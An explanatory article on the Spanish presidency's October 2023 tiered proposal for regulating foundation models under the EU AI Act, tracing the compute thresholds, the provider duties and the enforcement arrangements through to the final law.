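# The Spanish Council presidency's tiered proposal for foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations

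## The negotiations before October 2023 and the proposal in outline

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The EU institutions negotiated its final text between June and December 2023, and foundation models were one of the most contentious subjects. These are large AI models, such as the GPT-4 model behind ChatGPT, that are trained on broad data and can do many tasks. On 17 October 2023 Spain, which chaired the Council of the EU for the second half of that year, proposed sorting these models into tiers. Light duties would apply to every foundation model, and heavier ones to the most capable. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models, and the talks nearly failed before the negotiators agreed on a two-tier system in December. The October drafts used the term "foundation models", which the final law replaced with "general-purpose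 AI models".

### How the institutions negotiate

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament, which represents citizens, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must then adopt them in identical words. The formal procedure allows up to three readings. To shorten it, the institutions do most of their bargaining in trilogues, which are closed meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) traces the practice to the German Council presidency of 1994 and notes that it became standard under the Spanish presidency of 1995. The EU treaties still do not mention trilogues, but the institutions held 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term.

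Parliament sends its rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, together with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The presidency speaks for the Council. The Commission's formal role is to help the other two reach agreement, although Del Monte cites an expert who argues that it often negotiates hard to defend its own draft. All three work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. In its handbook for presidencies, the Council of the EU (2018) distinguishes political trilogues, which members of Parliament attend, from technical ones, where staff mostly work through the detail. Any deal remains provisional until the Council and the full Parliament approve it. They seldom change much at that stage, so the text the negotiators agree on usually becomes law.

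A presidency may draft a compromise on a single point or a whole text, but it needs a mandate to commit the other governments. Under the Council of the EU's *Legislative transparency approach* (2019), the first mandate comes either from the ministers, as a "general approach", or from Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. A working party of lower officials cannot give one. When a presidency wants to move beyond its mandate to meet Parliament, it goes back to Coreper for a revised one. Coreper's members can negotiate for their governments; the Council of the EU's *Coreper I* page states this for the deputy ambassadors, who make up one of the committee's two formations.

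The ambassadors' discussions took place under the Council's voting rule, which normally requires a text to have the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four governments, so three cannot stop a law on their own, however populous their countries are.

These rules explain the modest form of the October proposal. It appeared in an annex to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the presidency to the ambassadors ahead of the 24 October trilogue. The presidency already had a revised mandate on the classification of high-risk AI, which the ambassadors had given it on 29 September, and it hoped to close a deal. It had no such mandate on foundation models, and no government had yet committed itself to anything. It asked only for "early feedback"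 on possible compromises, which it called landing zones. It planned to try these out on Parliament, have technical staff turn them into articles, and then ask the ambassadors for a revised mandate before the 6 December trilogue.

### A law about uses, and models without a fixed use

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 mostly regulated the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the draft banned certain uses, set strict requirements for high-risk uses and required transparency for some low-risk ones. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

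The design came from EU product-safety law, where the manufacturer is responsible for the finished product. The AI Act gave this role to the provider, the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market. Suppliers of components, including pre-trained models, only had to cooperate. The Commission assumed that a company building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers. This was reasonable in 2021, when most models did one narrow task, such as classifying images.

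Classifying risk by purpose fits foundation models badly because they have no set purpose. The same model can write marketing copy in one product and rank job applicants in another, and only the second is a high-risk use under the Act. If the law regulates only the final use, the model's developer has few obligations, while the small firm behind the recruitment tool has to answer for training data and test results that it may never have seen. If the law instead treats the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it that way, the developer must meet requirements written for uses it cannot foresee. Kutterer also notes that developers had begun to serve end users directly through programming interfaces, so they no longer looked much like suppliers of parts.

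The negotiators therefore had to distinguish foundation models from general-purpose AI systems. The term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers coined in 2021, refers to the model alone. Parliament defined it as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model. Under the Council's later draft definition, which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes in its history of the negotiations, such a system can add ordinary software to the model and serves a variety of purposes through a user interface. For example, GPT-4 is a foundation model and ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system.

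They also needed a way to measure a model's size, and they used training compute, counted in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the training run. Some papers on the negotiations confuse this total with a speed. For example, a footnote in Kutterer's article defines FLOPs as operations per second, although the main text correctly refers to the cumulative amount.

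Total operations differ from operations per second as the distance a car has covered differs from its speed. A computing cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations in total. A cluster half as fast reaches the same total in 200 days. A legal threshold based on the total treats the two resulting models alike, whereas one based on speed would measure the machines, with little bearing on the models.

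### Earlier answers, 2021 to June 2023

Successive presidencies tried to fit general-purpose AI into the Commission's scheme. Slovenia took the narrowest view in late 2021. Under its new Article 52a, the Act would not cover general-purpose AI as such, and duties would arise only when someone marketed or used it for a specific application within the Act's scope. The French presidency reversed this presumption in 2022 by applying some of the high-risk obligations to general-purpose systems that might serve as high-risk systems or as components of them.

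The Czech presidency built on the French text, and the Council unanimously adopted the result as its general approach on 6 December 2022. Accounts of the Czech contribution differ somewhat. According to Taylor Wessing, the Czech government wanted high-risk general-purpose AI to meet all the obligations of high-risk systems. Kutterer describes the adopted compromise as an extension of certain requirements, with the details left to an implementing act (a later measure by the Commission), which let the governments avoid a clash over an issue that increasingly divided them. In both accounts, the obligations still depended on high-risk use, which left an obvious loophole, since a provider could avoid regulation by excluding high-risk uses in its usage policy.

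OpenAI had released ChatGPT days before the Council's vote, and by January 2023 the chatbot had more than 100 million users. Parliament took longer to agree its position, which gave it half a year to respond to ChatGPT. Its two lead committees agreed their text on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament confirmed its position on 14 June.

Parliament's answer was a new Article 28b, with duties for the providers of all foundation models regardless of how anyone used them. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, went through the list. Providers would have to:

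- show that they had identified and reduced the risks they could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- examine whether their data sources were suitable and what biases they might contain
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity
- conform to sustainability standards
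- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that built on the model
- register the model in an EU database

Providers whose models powered generative systems, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

The two institutions entered the trilogues with very different positions. The Council wanted to regulate products, and only where high-risk uses were possible, while Parliament wanted to regulate all foundation models. Parliament's approach closed the loophole the Council had left, but it also gave a start-up's modest model the same duties as the largest model of an American technology company. A tiered system could address that problem.

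### The October proposal

The first two political trilogues, on 14 June and 18 July, covered general priorities and less controversial parts of the Act. The tiers came up at the third, on 2 and 3 October, and the idea appears to have been the Commission's. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays a report by the news outlet Contexte, in which a Commission source described a suggestion made verbally at the meeting. Foundation models in general would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and those with "significant impact" would face further obligations, such as evaluation or third-party audits. The dividing line was not yet clear, although another source thought that size could be a criterion. The EU policy news site Euractiv also reported that the Commission was the first to suggest the tiers. Both accounts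 are press reports rather than official records. Open Future had recommended a similar approach in July, so it had an interest in pointing out the resemblance.

Spain consulted the other governments between 4 and 12 October and then set out its version in the note of 17 October. All providers of foundation models would have to document and evaluate their models before release, and afterwards give the companies building on them the information and access they needed. Providers of "very capable" foundation models, which were more advanced than the best existing models and had abilities that might not yet be fully understood, would also have to arrange outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm), set up a system for assessing and reducing risks, and undergo regular compliance checks. The red-teaming and risk duties would also apply to a third group, general-purpose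 AI systems used at scale, because of their wide adoption. Training compute would be the first indication that a model was very capable, and a new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules.

The presidency's proposal kept the Council's focus on products and their uses, but it strengthened a weak point in the Council's earlier text. It would require providers that ruled out high-risk uses to detect and prevent them. It also adopted Parliament's principle that a model's developer has obligations regardless of the final use. The presidency argued that the basic duties were needed because companies further down the chain cannot build safe and lawful systems on a model they know too little about. It justified the heavier duties by pointing to possible "systemic risk", such as risks to life or public health and damage to democratic processes through massive disinformation.

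The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint industry statement with the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, described the plan as a "three-tiered regulatory approach". The description is convenient but slightly misleading, because the tiers do not form a single scale. Very capable models are a subset of foundation models, but the third category covers systems used at scale. A very popular chatbot could fall under the stricter duties even if it ran on an unremarkable model, and a very capable model could power a product with few users. Where a popular product ran on a very capable model, both sets of duties would apply, possibly to two different companies. The presidency acknowledged that how risk mitigation at the two levels would interact needed further thought.

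### From the October note to the law

IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023) reports that negotiators at the 24 October trilogue agreed on how to classify high-risk AI but gave only general guidance on foundation models. They barely discussed prohibitions and police uses, which left much to settle in December. During November the presidency turned its outline into legal text, including the supervision plan summarised in Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the presidency then had to revise its compromise for the ambassadors' meeting of 1 December because France, Germany and Italy did not support it.

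The talks ended on 8 December according to Kutterer, or on 9 December according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | The Spanish presidency sends its tiered proposal to the member states' ambassadors |
| 24 October 2023 | Fourth political trilogue; agreement on a tiered approach appears within reach |
| 5 November 2023 | The presidency presents a draft text with duties for foundation models |
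| 7 November 2023 | The presidency proposes that the Commission supervise these duties |
| 9 November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules at a Council working-party meeting |
| 18 November 2023 | A joint paper by the three governments in favour of codes of conduct becomes public |
| 19 November 2023 | The Commission circulates a compromise that speaks of "general-purpose AI models" |
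| 28 November 2023 | The presidency revises its compromise |
| 6 to 8 December 2023 | Final trilogue; the negotiators reach a provisional agreement with two tiers |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |

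## How a model would be placed in the stricter tier

Spain wanted the heavier duties to fall only on the most capable models, but in October 2023 there was no agreed way to measure how capable a model was. The presidency proposed using training compute as a proxy for capability. Negotiators then argued over where to set the threshold, and critics disputed whether compute has much to do with risk.

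### The October criteria

In its note of 17 October, the Council of the EU presidency explained that it relied on compute because nobody yet had tools to predict or measure what the most advanced models could do, so researchers had turned to proxies such as training FLOPs. The presidency did not set a number for the threshold but tied it to the compute expected of the best-performing models of 2024 and 2025, so that it would cover the most advanced models when the Act entered into force.

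A model that crossed the threshold would be presumed very capable, and the provider would bear the burden of proving otherwise. The provider would have to notify the AI Office, and could use the notification to argue that the model did not belong in the tier. In exceptional cases, notably after an investigation prompted by a warning from scientists, the Office could also place a model in the tier even if it fell below the threshold.

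The presidency expected the compute test to need revision, because it was based on very recent research that covered only large language models, and because models were becoming more efficient. The Commission would therefore adopt implementing acts with better methods for measuring capabilities, and adjust the threshold to match. The presidency also suggested using the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model as metrics. To allow those applications to be counted, every provider registering a high-risk system would have to name the foundation model it was built on.

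User numbers mattered only for the separate category of general-purpose AI systems used at scale. The presidency proposed a threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, with both figures in square brackets to mark them as provisional. A provider above the threshold could ask for an exemption if its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The duties could also extend to a system below the threshold if its risks could not be handled at the model level.

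### From an open number to 10²⁵

Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2023) in October that any definition would include models such as ChatGPT, but that negotiators were still looking for technical criteria. The presidency's draft of 5 November renamed the upper tier "high-impact" but postponed the choice of criteria. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Council wanted the Commission to set them in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament objected that such an important decision belonged in the law itself. On 8 November the offices of Tudorache and the other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, sent fellow members their own first set of criteria.

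The Commission's compromise of 19 November returned to computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk. Later that month, Agence Europe's *AI Act European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Members of Parliament had suggested criteria that could change with the technology and an exclusion for models used in fundamental research.

The Council of the EU presidency's draft of 28 November was the first presidency text to include a numerical threshold. A model would be presumed to qualify for the tier if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The presidency took the business-user figure from its October category for systems and applied it to models. A model with modest capabilities could therefore enter the upper tier through popularity alone, which fitted poorly with the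 draft's definition of a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities.

The December deal changed both the compute test and the user test. Kutterer, working from a leaked draft of 7 December, reports a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the November figure. A model's user count no longer placed it in the tier automatically, but became one of several criteria for deciding individual cases.

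| Text | Compute test | Role of user numbers | How the test can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency note, 17 October 2023 | A FLOP threshold, number left open | Separate category for systems with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | Implementing acts |
| Presidency draft, 5 November 2023 | None fixed; Commission to set criteria within 18 months | None fixed | Secondary legislation |
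| Presidency text, 28 November 2023 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 business users suffice on their own | Implementing acts |
| December deal, draft of 7 December 2023 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A criterion for individual decisions | Delegated acts |
| Article 51 and Annex XIII, in force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A criterion for individual decisions | Delegated acts |

Kutterer reports that the figures under discussion ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, but gives no reason for the tenfold cut. Kutterer traces the idea of an exact threshold to a July 2023 paper on frontier models, which gave 10²⁶ as an example of the compute at which dangerous capabilities might appear. How the lower figure relates to that argument is unclear, according to Kutterer. One possible reason for the cut is that the upper tier covers models that match the most advanced ones, and a threshold above the compute of those models would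 have excluded them. This is an inference from the wording of the law, not a documented motive.

The use of delegated acts in the last column of the table also reflects a concession to Parliament. The presidency preferred implementing acts because they go through a committee of the member states. With a delegated act, the Commission decides by itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it can move the compute threshold without reopening the law.

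### What the definitions cover

The legal condition is that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the compute figure is only evidence of them. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The October note had described models *beyond* the state of the art, so a model that only equalled the best on the market might not have qualified, but from 28 November onwards it would have.

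The definition of systemic risk builds on that condition. The final wording, reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The condition is easier to meet in the final text than in Kutterer's account of the December draft, which joins reach and harm with "and" instead of "or".

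Kutterer calls these definitions tautological. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, and its risks are systemic if they are specific to such capabilities. It remains unclear which risks qualify. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 listed disinformation, bias, cybersecurity and many other risks, but Kutterer notes that most had already appeared in smaller predecessors. On a strict reading, a risk that smaller models share is not specific to the advanced ones, however serious it becomes.

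The definition is also relative, so a model that matches the best today may fall well behind within a year even though its abilities have not changed. On the definition alone, it might then leave the tier. But its training compute stays the same, so the presumption continues to apply unless the provider rebuts it or the Commission raises the threshold.

### Calculating, notifying and contesting

A provider can estimate training compute before training begins. For the usual kind of language model, the total number of operations is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

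For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the final threshold but 38% of the November threshold. Under the November text, the model would have entered the tier automatically only if it had 10,000 business users. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same data, would need about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

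The final law can require early notice because the total training compute is predictable. The November text gave providers two weeks after their model met the test. The two weeks can also start when it becomes known that the model *will* meet the condition, according to *Article 52* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's information site. A company that has committed to a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore cannot wait until the model is finished to give notice.

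The provider may submit arguments against classification with its notification. The November draft required "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, did not present systemic risks. If the Commission found them insufficient, the model stayed in the tier. Kutterer compares this procedure to the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which large technology companies can dispute their status as "gatekeepers" with the Commission. A platform that disputes its classification under the Digital Services Act has to go to court instead. Kutterer suggests that the negotiators may have included the right to rebut because so little was known about the systemic risks of these models.

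The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The November draft had listed three groups of criteria for such decisions: the size of the model or its data, the cost of training, and performance benchmarks. The final list, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce in part, has seven:

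- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- training compute, or stand-ins such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which counts as high from 10,000 registered business users
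- the number of registered end users

The November user test thus survived in a weaker form. A popular model with modest compute does not enter the tier by default, but the Commission can consider its popularity when deciding whether to designate it. The final criterion drops the figure of 45 million end users without replacing it. In guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the AI Act Service Desk notes that the underlying model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation.

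After six months, a designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* says the request must contain objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. According to *Article 52 Procedure*, the Commission must also publish a current list of the models in the tier, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

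### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Google objected to the whole approach in October 2023 in a non-paper, an informal position paper, entitled *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only when the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same. In practice, developers constantly improve all three and can get better performance from fewer operations. Google cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well, and models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. It also cited LoRA, but this example is weaker because LoRA is a low-compute method for adapting an already trained model and does not reduce the compute of the original training.

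Google also gave the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOPs, where one developer checks its data carefully and tests the model for safety, while the other does neither. The models would carry different risks despite using equal compute, but this weakens the proposal less than Google suggested. The upper tier was meant to make the careless developer assess and reduce its risks, so the threshold only has to identify the models that need checking, not predict the result of the check.

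The non-paper was equally critical of user numbers as a criterion, because they become known only after release, fluctuate, and reveal little about what people do with a model. A model with few users could cause great harm if those users made decisions in critical sectors, while millions might use another for trivial tasks. Malicious users would look for a permissive application whether or not it was popular.

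Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It conceded that such tests were immature and that capability was not the same as risk, since a weaker model could do more harm in a dangerous setting. It therefore wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. This would have left the law with no fixed criterion for the tier, which suited a developer of very large models. Crash tests follow an established procedure, but no comparable procedure existed for foundation models, which is why the presidency had chosen compute.

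The European AI Forum and its three co-signing companies did not oppose tiers as such, but they rejected the compute test more sweepingly than Google did. In their statement of 24 October, they denied any correlation between FLOPs and capabilities, conceding only that a model with many FLOPs may be large. This goes too far, as even Google acknowledged an association. They also mistook FLOPs for operations per second and connected them with ordinary processors rather than the graphics processors developers use to train large models. More practically, they objected that a fixed metric would need constant updating and would be easy to circumvent.

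The Forum proposed to sort models by openness instead. Providers that published their model, documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations, subject to protection for business secrets. Closed models would face outside red-teaming, risk management and regular audits. Under this rule, a small closed model would have heavier duties than the largest open one. Publishing a model helps outsiders examine it, but may also let users remove its safety filters, a danger that Google's non-paper raised about some forms of release.

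In the last days of the negotiations, researchers at Stanford CRFM, the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, argued for a third approach. They held that governments should scrutinise models according to their demonstrated impact on society, and that the AI Office should set the threshold and be able to change it quickly. They offered seven possible measures:

- paying customers
- applications built on the model
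- high-risk systems built on it
- total users of all those applications
- total users of the high-risk systems
- the number of high-risk areas in which those systems operate
- queries to the model

All providers would know how many paying customers they had. Data for the three measures on high-risk systems could come from the EU register if each entry named the underlying model, which the presidency had also suggested in October. The other measures would need more cooperation or market surveillance. The researchers presented their plan as a compromise between the negotiators rather than an ideal law, and allowed for other measures if nobody could measure impact satisfactorily in time.

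Impact is a better guide than compute to the harm that a widely used model can do through ordinary errors or bias. But it can't be measured until people have begun to use the model, so it is a poor guide to a new model with a dangerous ability. Compute is available before release but contains no information about use. The final law starts with compute and leaves impact to the Commission's judgement. Its recital 111 requires thresholds to be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* shows that individual designation should rest on an overall assessment of the criteria, not on a single figure. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a summary updated in October 2026, describes the result as a law that regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

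### The threshold since the deal

The critics correctly predicted that a fixed threshold would become outdated. In July 2025 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief the member states that September on plans to update it. According to Bertuzzi (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, and expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

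AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still has the figure of 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act. The rules for models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Counts of the models above the line vary widely. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributes a count of 12 "notable" models in April to the research group Epoch AI. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives Epoch's count for May as more than 30. One month's growth is unlikely to explain the gap, and the word "notable" suggests that the first count was narrower. Both figures are second-hand, so they are better evidence that many models are above the line than of the exact number.

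Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need less and less compute for the same performance. If that rate had held for the three years after the December 2023 deal, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁵ ÷ 6³), less than half a percent of the threshold. The calculation is only illustrative, since progress differs between tasks, but it supports Google's warning that a compute threshold can overlook capable models. Under the Act's relative definition, a model with the abilities of 2023 may no longer belong in the upper tier, but any harm it could do in 2023 does not disappear because newer models are better.

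A higher threshold would make the tier less crowded but would make the second problem worse. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, which is a reason to be cautious about outside counts of models above any threshold. His statement doesn't show how many of these models exceeded 10²⁵. But if the EU had kept the November figure of 10²⁶, its compute test would have missed most of the Claude models released that year, and the Commission would have had to bring them into the tier by other means.

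## What providers would have to do and who would enforce it

A model's tier would determine what its provider had to do, and the negotiators rewrote those duties several times in the autumn of 2023. Only second-hand summaries describe the early November drafts, so a duty marked "not reported" in the table may still have been in them.

| Duty | October note | Early November drafts | 28 November text | Law in force |
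|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All models | All models | All models | All models, except some open-source ones |
| Information for downstream developers | All models | Systems licensed for high-risk use | All models | All models, except some open-source ones |
| Copyright measures and training-data summary | All models | Copyright compliance for all models; summary not reported | All models | All models |
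| Model evaluation | All models | Not reported | All models | Upper tier |
| Red-teaming | Outside testers, for the upper tier and widely used systems | Internal or outside teams, for the upper tier | Only a description of any testing done | Upper tier, by internal or outside testers |
| Independent audit | Upper tier and widely used systems | Upper tier | None | None |
| Systemic-risk assessment | Upper tier and widely used systems | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |
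| Incident reporting | None | Not reported | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Cybersecurity | None | Not reported | Upper tier | Upper tier |

### Duties for every model

Every version of the rules required providers to document their models. In October the Spanish presidency wanted a record of the model and its training, including the results of the provider's own red-teaming. Annexes to the text it circulated on 28 November set out the details. Providers would have to describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of the training data and how they had filtered it, the computing resources, and their evaluation and red-teaming methods. The law keeps most of this list but requires the description of evaluation and red-teaming methods only in the upper tier. It also adds energy consumption to the basic documentation. In November the presidency had only asked governments whether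 codes for the upper tier might cover energy consumption.

The October note would have let downstream developers, the companies that build products on a model, test the model as well as read about it. By 28 November, the proposal no longer included the right to test. It required providers to give downstream developers documentation that provided a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits, subject to trade secrets, and the law takes the same approach. Kutterer points out that companies building on narrow, single-purpose models did not get the same right to documentation. They still have to negotiate for information by contract, although biased training data can affect those models too.

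The copyright duties changed little. EU law lets rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data, and the October note would have made providers show that they had taken adequate measures to respect these opt-outs. From 28 November the duty was to have a policy for respecting them, which is somewhat easier to show. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

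The duty to evaluate models changed the most. Both the October note and Article C of the November text required every provider to evaluate its model with standardised tools. Kutterer's account of the December deal lists evaluation only among the upper tier's duties, and the duty is now in Article 55. Other providers must document the results of evaluations but have no separate duty to carry them out. This spares small developers an expense, but it may also leave the Commission with less information about models just below the compute threshold, which it must decide whether to designate individually.

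The October note placed the duty to make AI-generated content detectable on providers of AI systems. The November text moved it to providers of models, and the final law moved it back to providers of systems.

### Outside testing and audit

Under the October plan, the AI Office would vet outside experts for red-teaming and keep a register of them. Providers would choose testers from the register and send the Office the results. The presidency took the idea from the "trusted flaggers" in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must give priority to these flaggers' reports of illegal content.

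The Office would also organise regular checks by independent auditors or researchers. The note described these as checks on the transparency obligations, so the auditors would not necessarily judge how well a provider had assessed its risks.

The early November drafts already allowed more choice. Taylor Wessing reports that providers of the most powerful models would have had to register them in the EU database, assess systemic risks and accept audits. According to Akin Gump, the governance draft of 7 November provided for adversarial evaluations by either internal or qualified external teams. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* notes that the Commission could delegate audits to independent auditors or vetted red-testers.

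Three weeks later the presidency had dropped both requirements. Article D of its 28 November text gave upper-tier providers four duties: to help the Commission draw up codes of practice, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article D did not require red-teaming. The only reference to it was in the documentation annex, under which providers would describe adversarial testing "where applicable".

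The December negotiations restored part of what the presidency had given up. Article 55 requires upper-tier providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, allow either internal or independent external testing, so a provider can comply without letting an outsider test its model. Kutterer also found the rules on outside researchers' access to advanced models "noticeably lacking".

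Incident reporting and cybersecurity duties were added after the October note, which had neither. They address problems that testing before release cannot settle, such as harm that appears in use or the theft of a model. According to *Robust governance for the AI Act* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Novelli and colleagues consider the line between the tiers crucial because only upper-tier models carry these heavier safety duties.

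### Widely used systems and open-source models

In November, the presidency dropped the October plan's separate group of widely used general-purpose AI systems. Its 28 November text still had an Article Z for general-purpose systems, but the article dealt with high-risk uses. If customers could use a system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to state the permitted high-risk uses and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements.

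The law contains neither the duties based on scale nor Article Z. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties itself. Some popular products come under the Digital Services Act instead. A draft recital of 28 November presumed that models built into very large platforms or search engines met the corresponding AI Act duties through that law, unless significant new systemic risks appeared. A popular chatbot receives no extra scrutiny under either law if it runs on a lower-tier model and does not count as a platform or search engine.

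For open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, the October note offered only a forum for cooperation with the AI Office. On 28 November the presidency asked governments whether they could accept an exemption from the Act's requirements for open-source models without systemic risk. The final, narrower exemption frees providers from the duties to prepare technical documentation and to give information to downstream developers if the licence allows free use and modification and the parameters, architecture and usage information are public. Providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model does not reveal what data it was trained on. The exemption does not cover the upper tier, so openness does not replace risk management there, as the European AI Forum had wanted.

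### Who enforces the rules

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the presidency wanted a central supervisor for models because the necessary expertise was scarce. Under its October note, the AI Office could share staff and facilities with existing Commission bodies. Levies on very capable models and widely used systems could pay for additional staff, but the law has no such levy.

The 28 November text gave the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models, to be exercised through the AI Office. National authorities could ask it to act but could not open their own cases against a model's provider under these rules. The procedure, which the law largely keeps, runs from questions to coercion:

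1. The Office asks for documents or other information, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and the final law expressly mentions source code.
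3. The Commission can tell the provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. It can impose a fine, after giving the provider a chance to respond.

The Office's power to evaluate models partly replaces the regular audits proposed in October, but an evaluation happens only if the Office decides to open one.

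The scientific panel can prompt such a decision by sending the Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. The Commission must then inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it uses its powers. The Commission chooses the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions. It did not appoint them until June 2026, when 60 members began two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

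The November text left the maximum fine blank, at "[X]%" of worldwide turnover. The law sets it at 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03), and can be far more than 3% of their turnover.

### What a code of practice does

The Act sets out duties in broad terms, and a code of practice supplies details such as how thorough a systemic-risk assessment has to be. In October the presidency had planned a voluntary code on risk management for the most capable models. Article E of the November text extended codes to both tiers. A provider that followed an approved code would have a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities would treat it as compliant unless they could show otherwise.

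In the final law, only a harmonised European standard creates that presumption. Until one exists, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that declines to sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The November text had included self-regulatory schemes among these means, but the law does not mention them. The duties bind all providers whether or not they sign the code, whereas France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct without initial sanctions.

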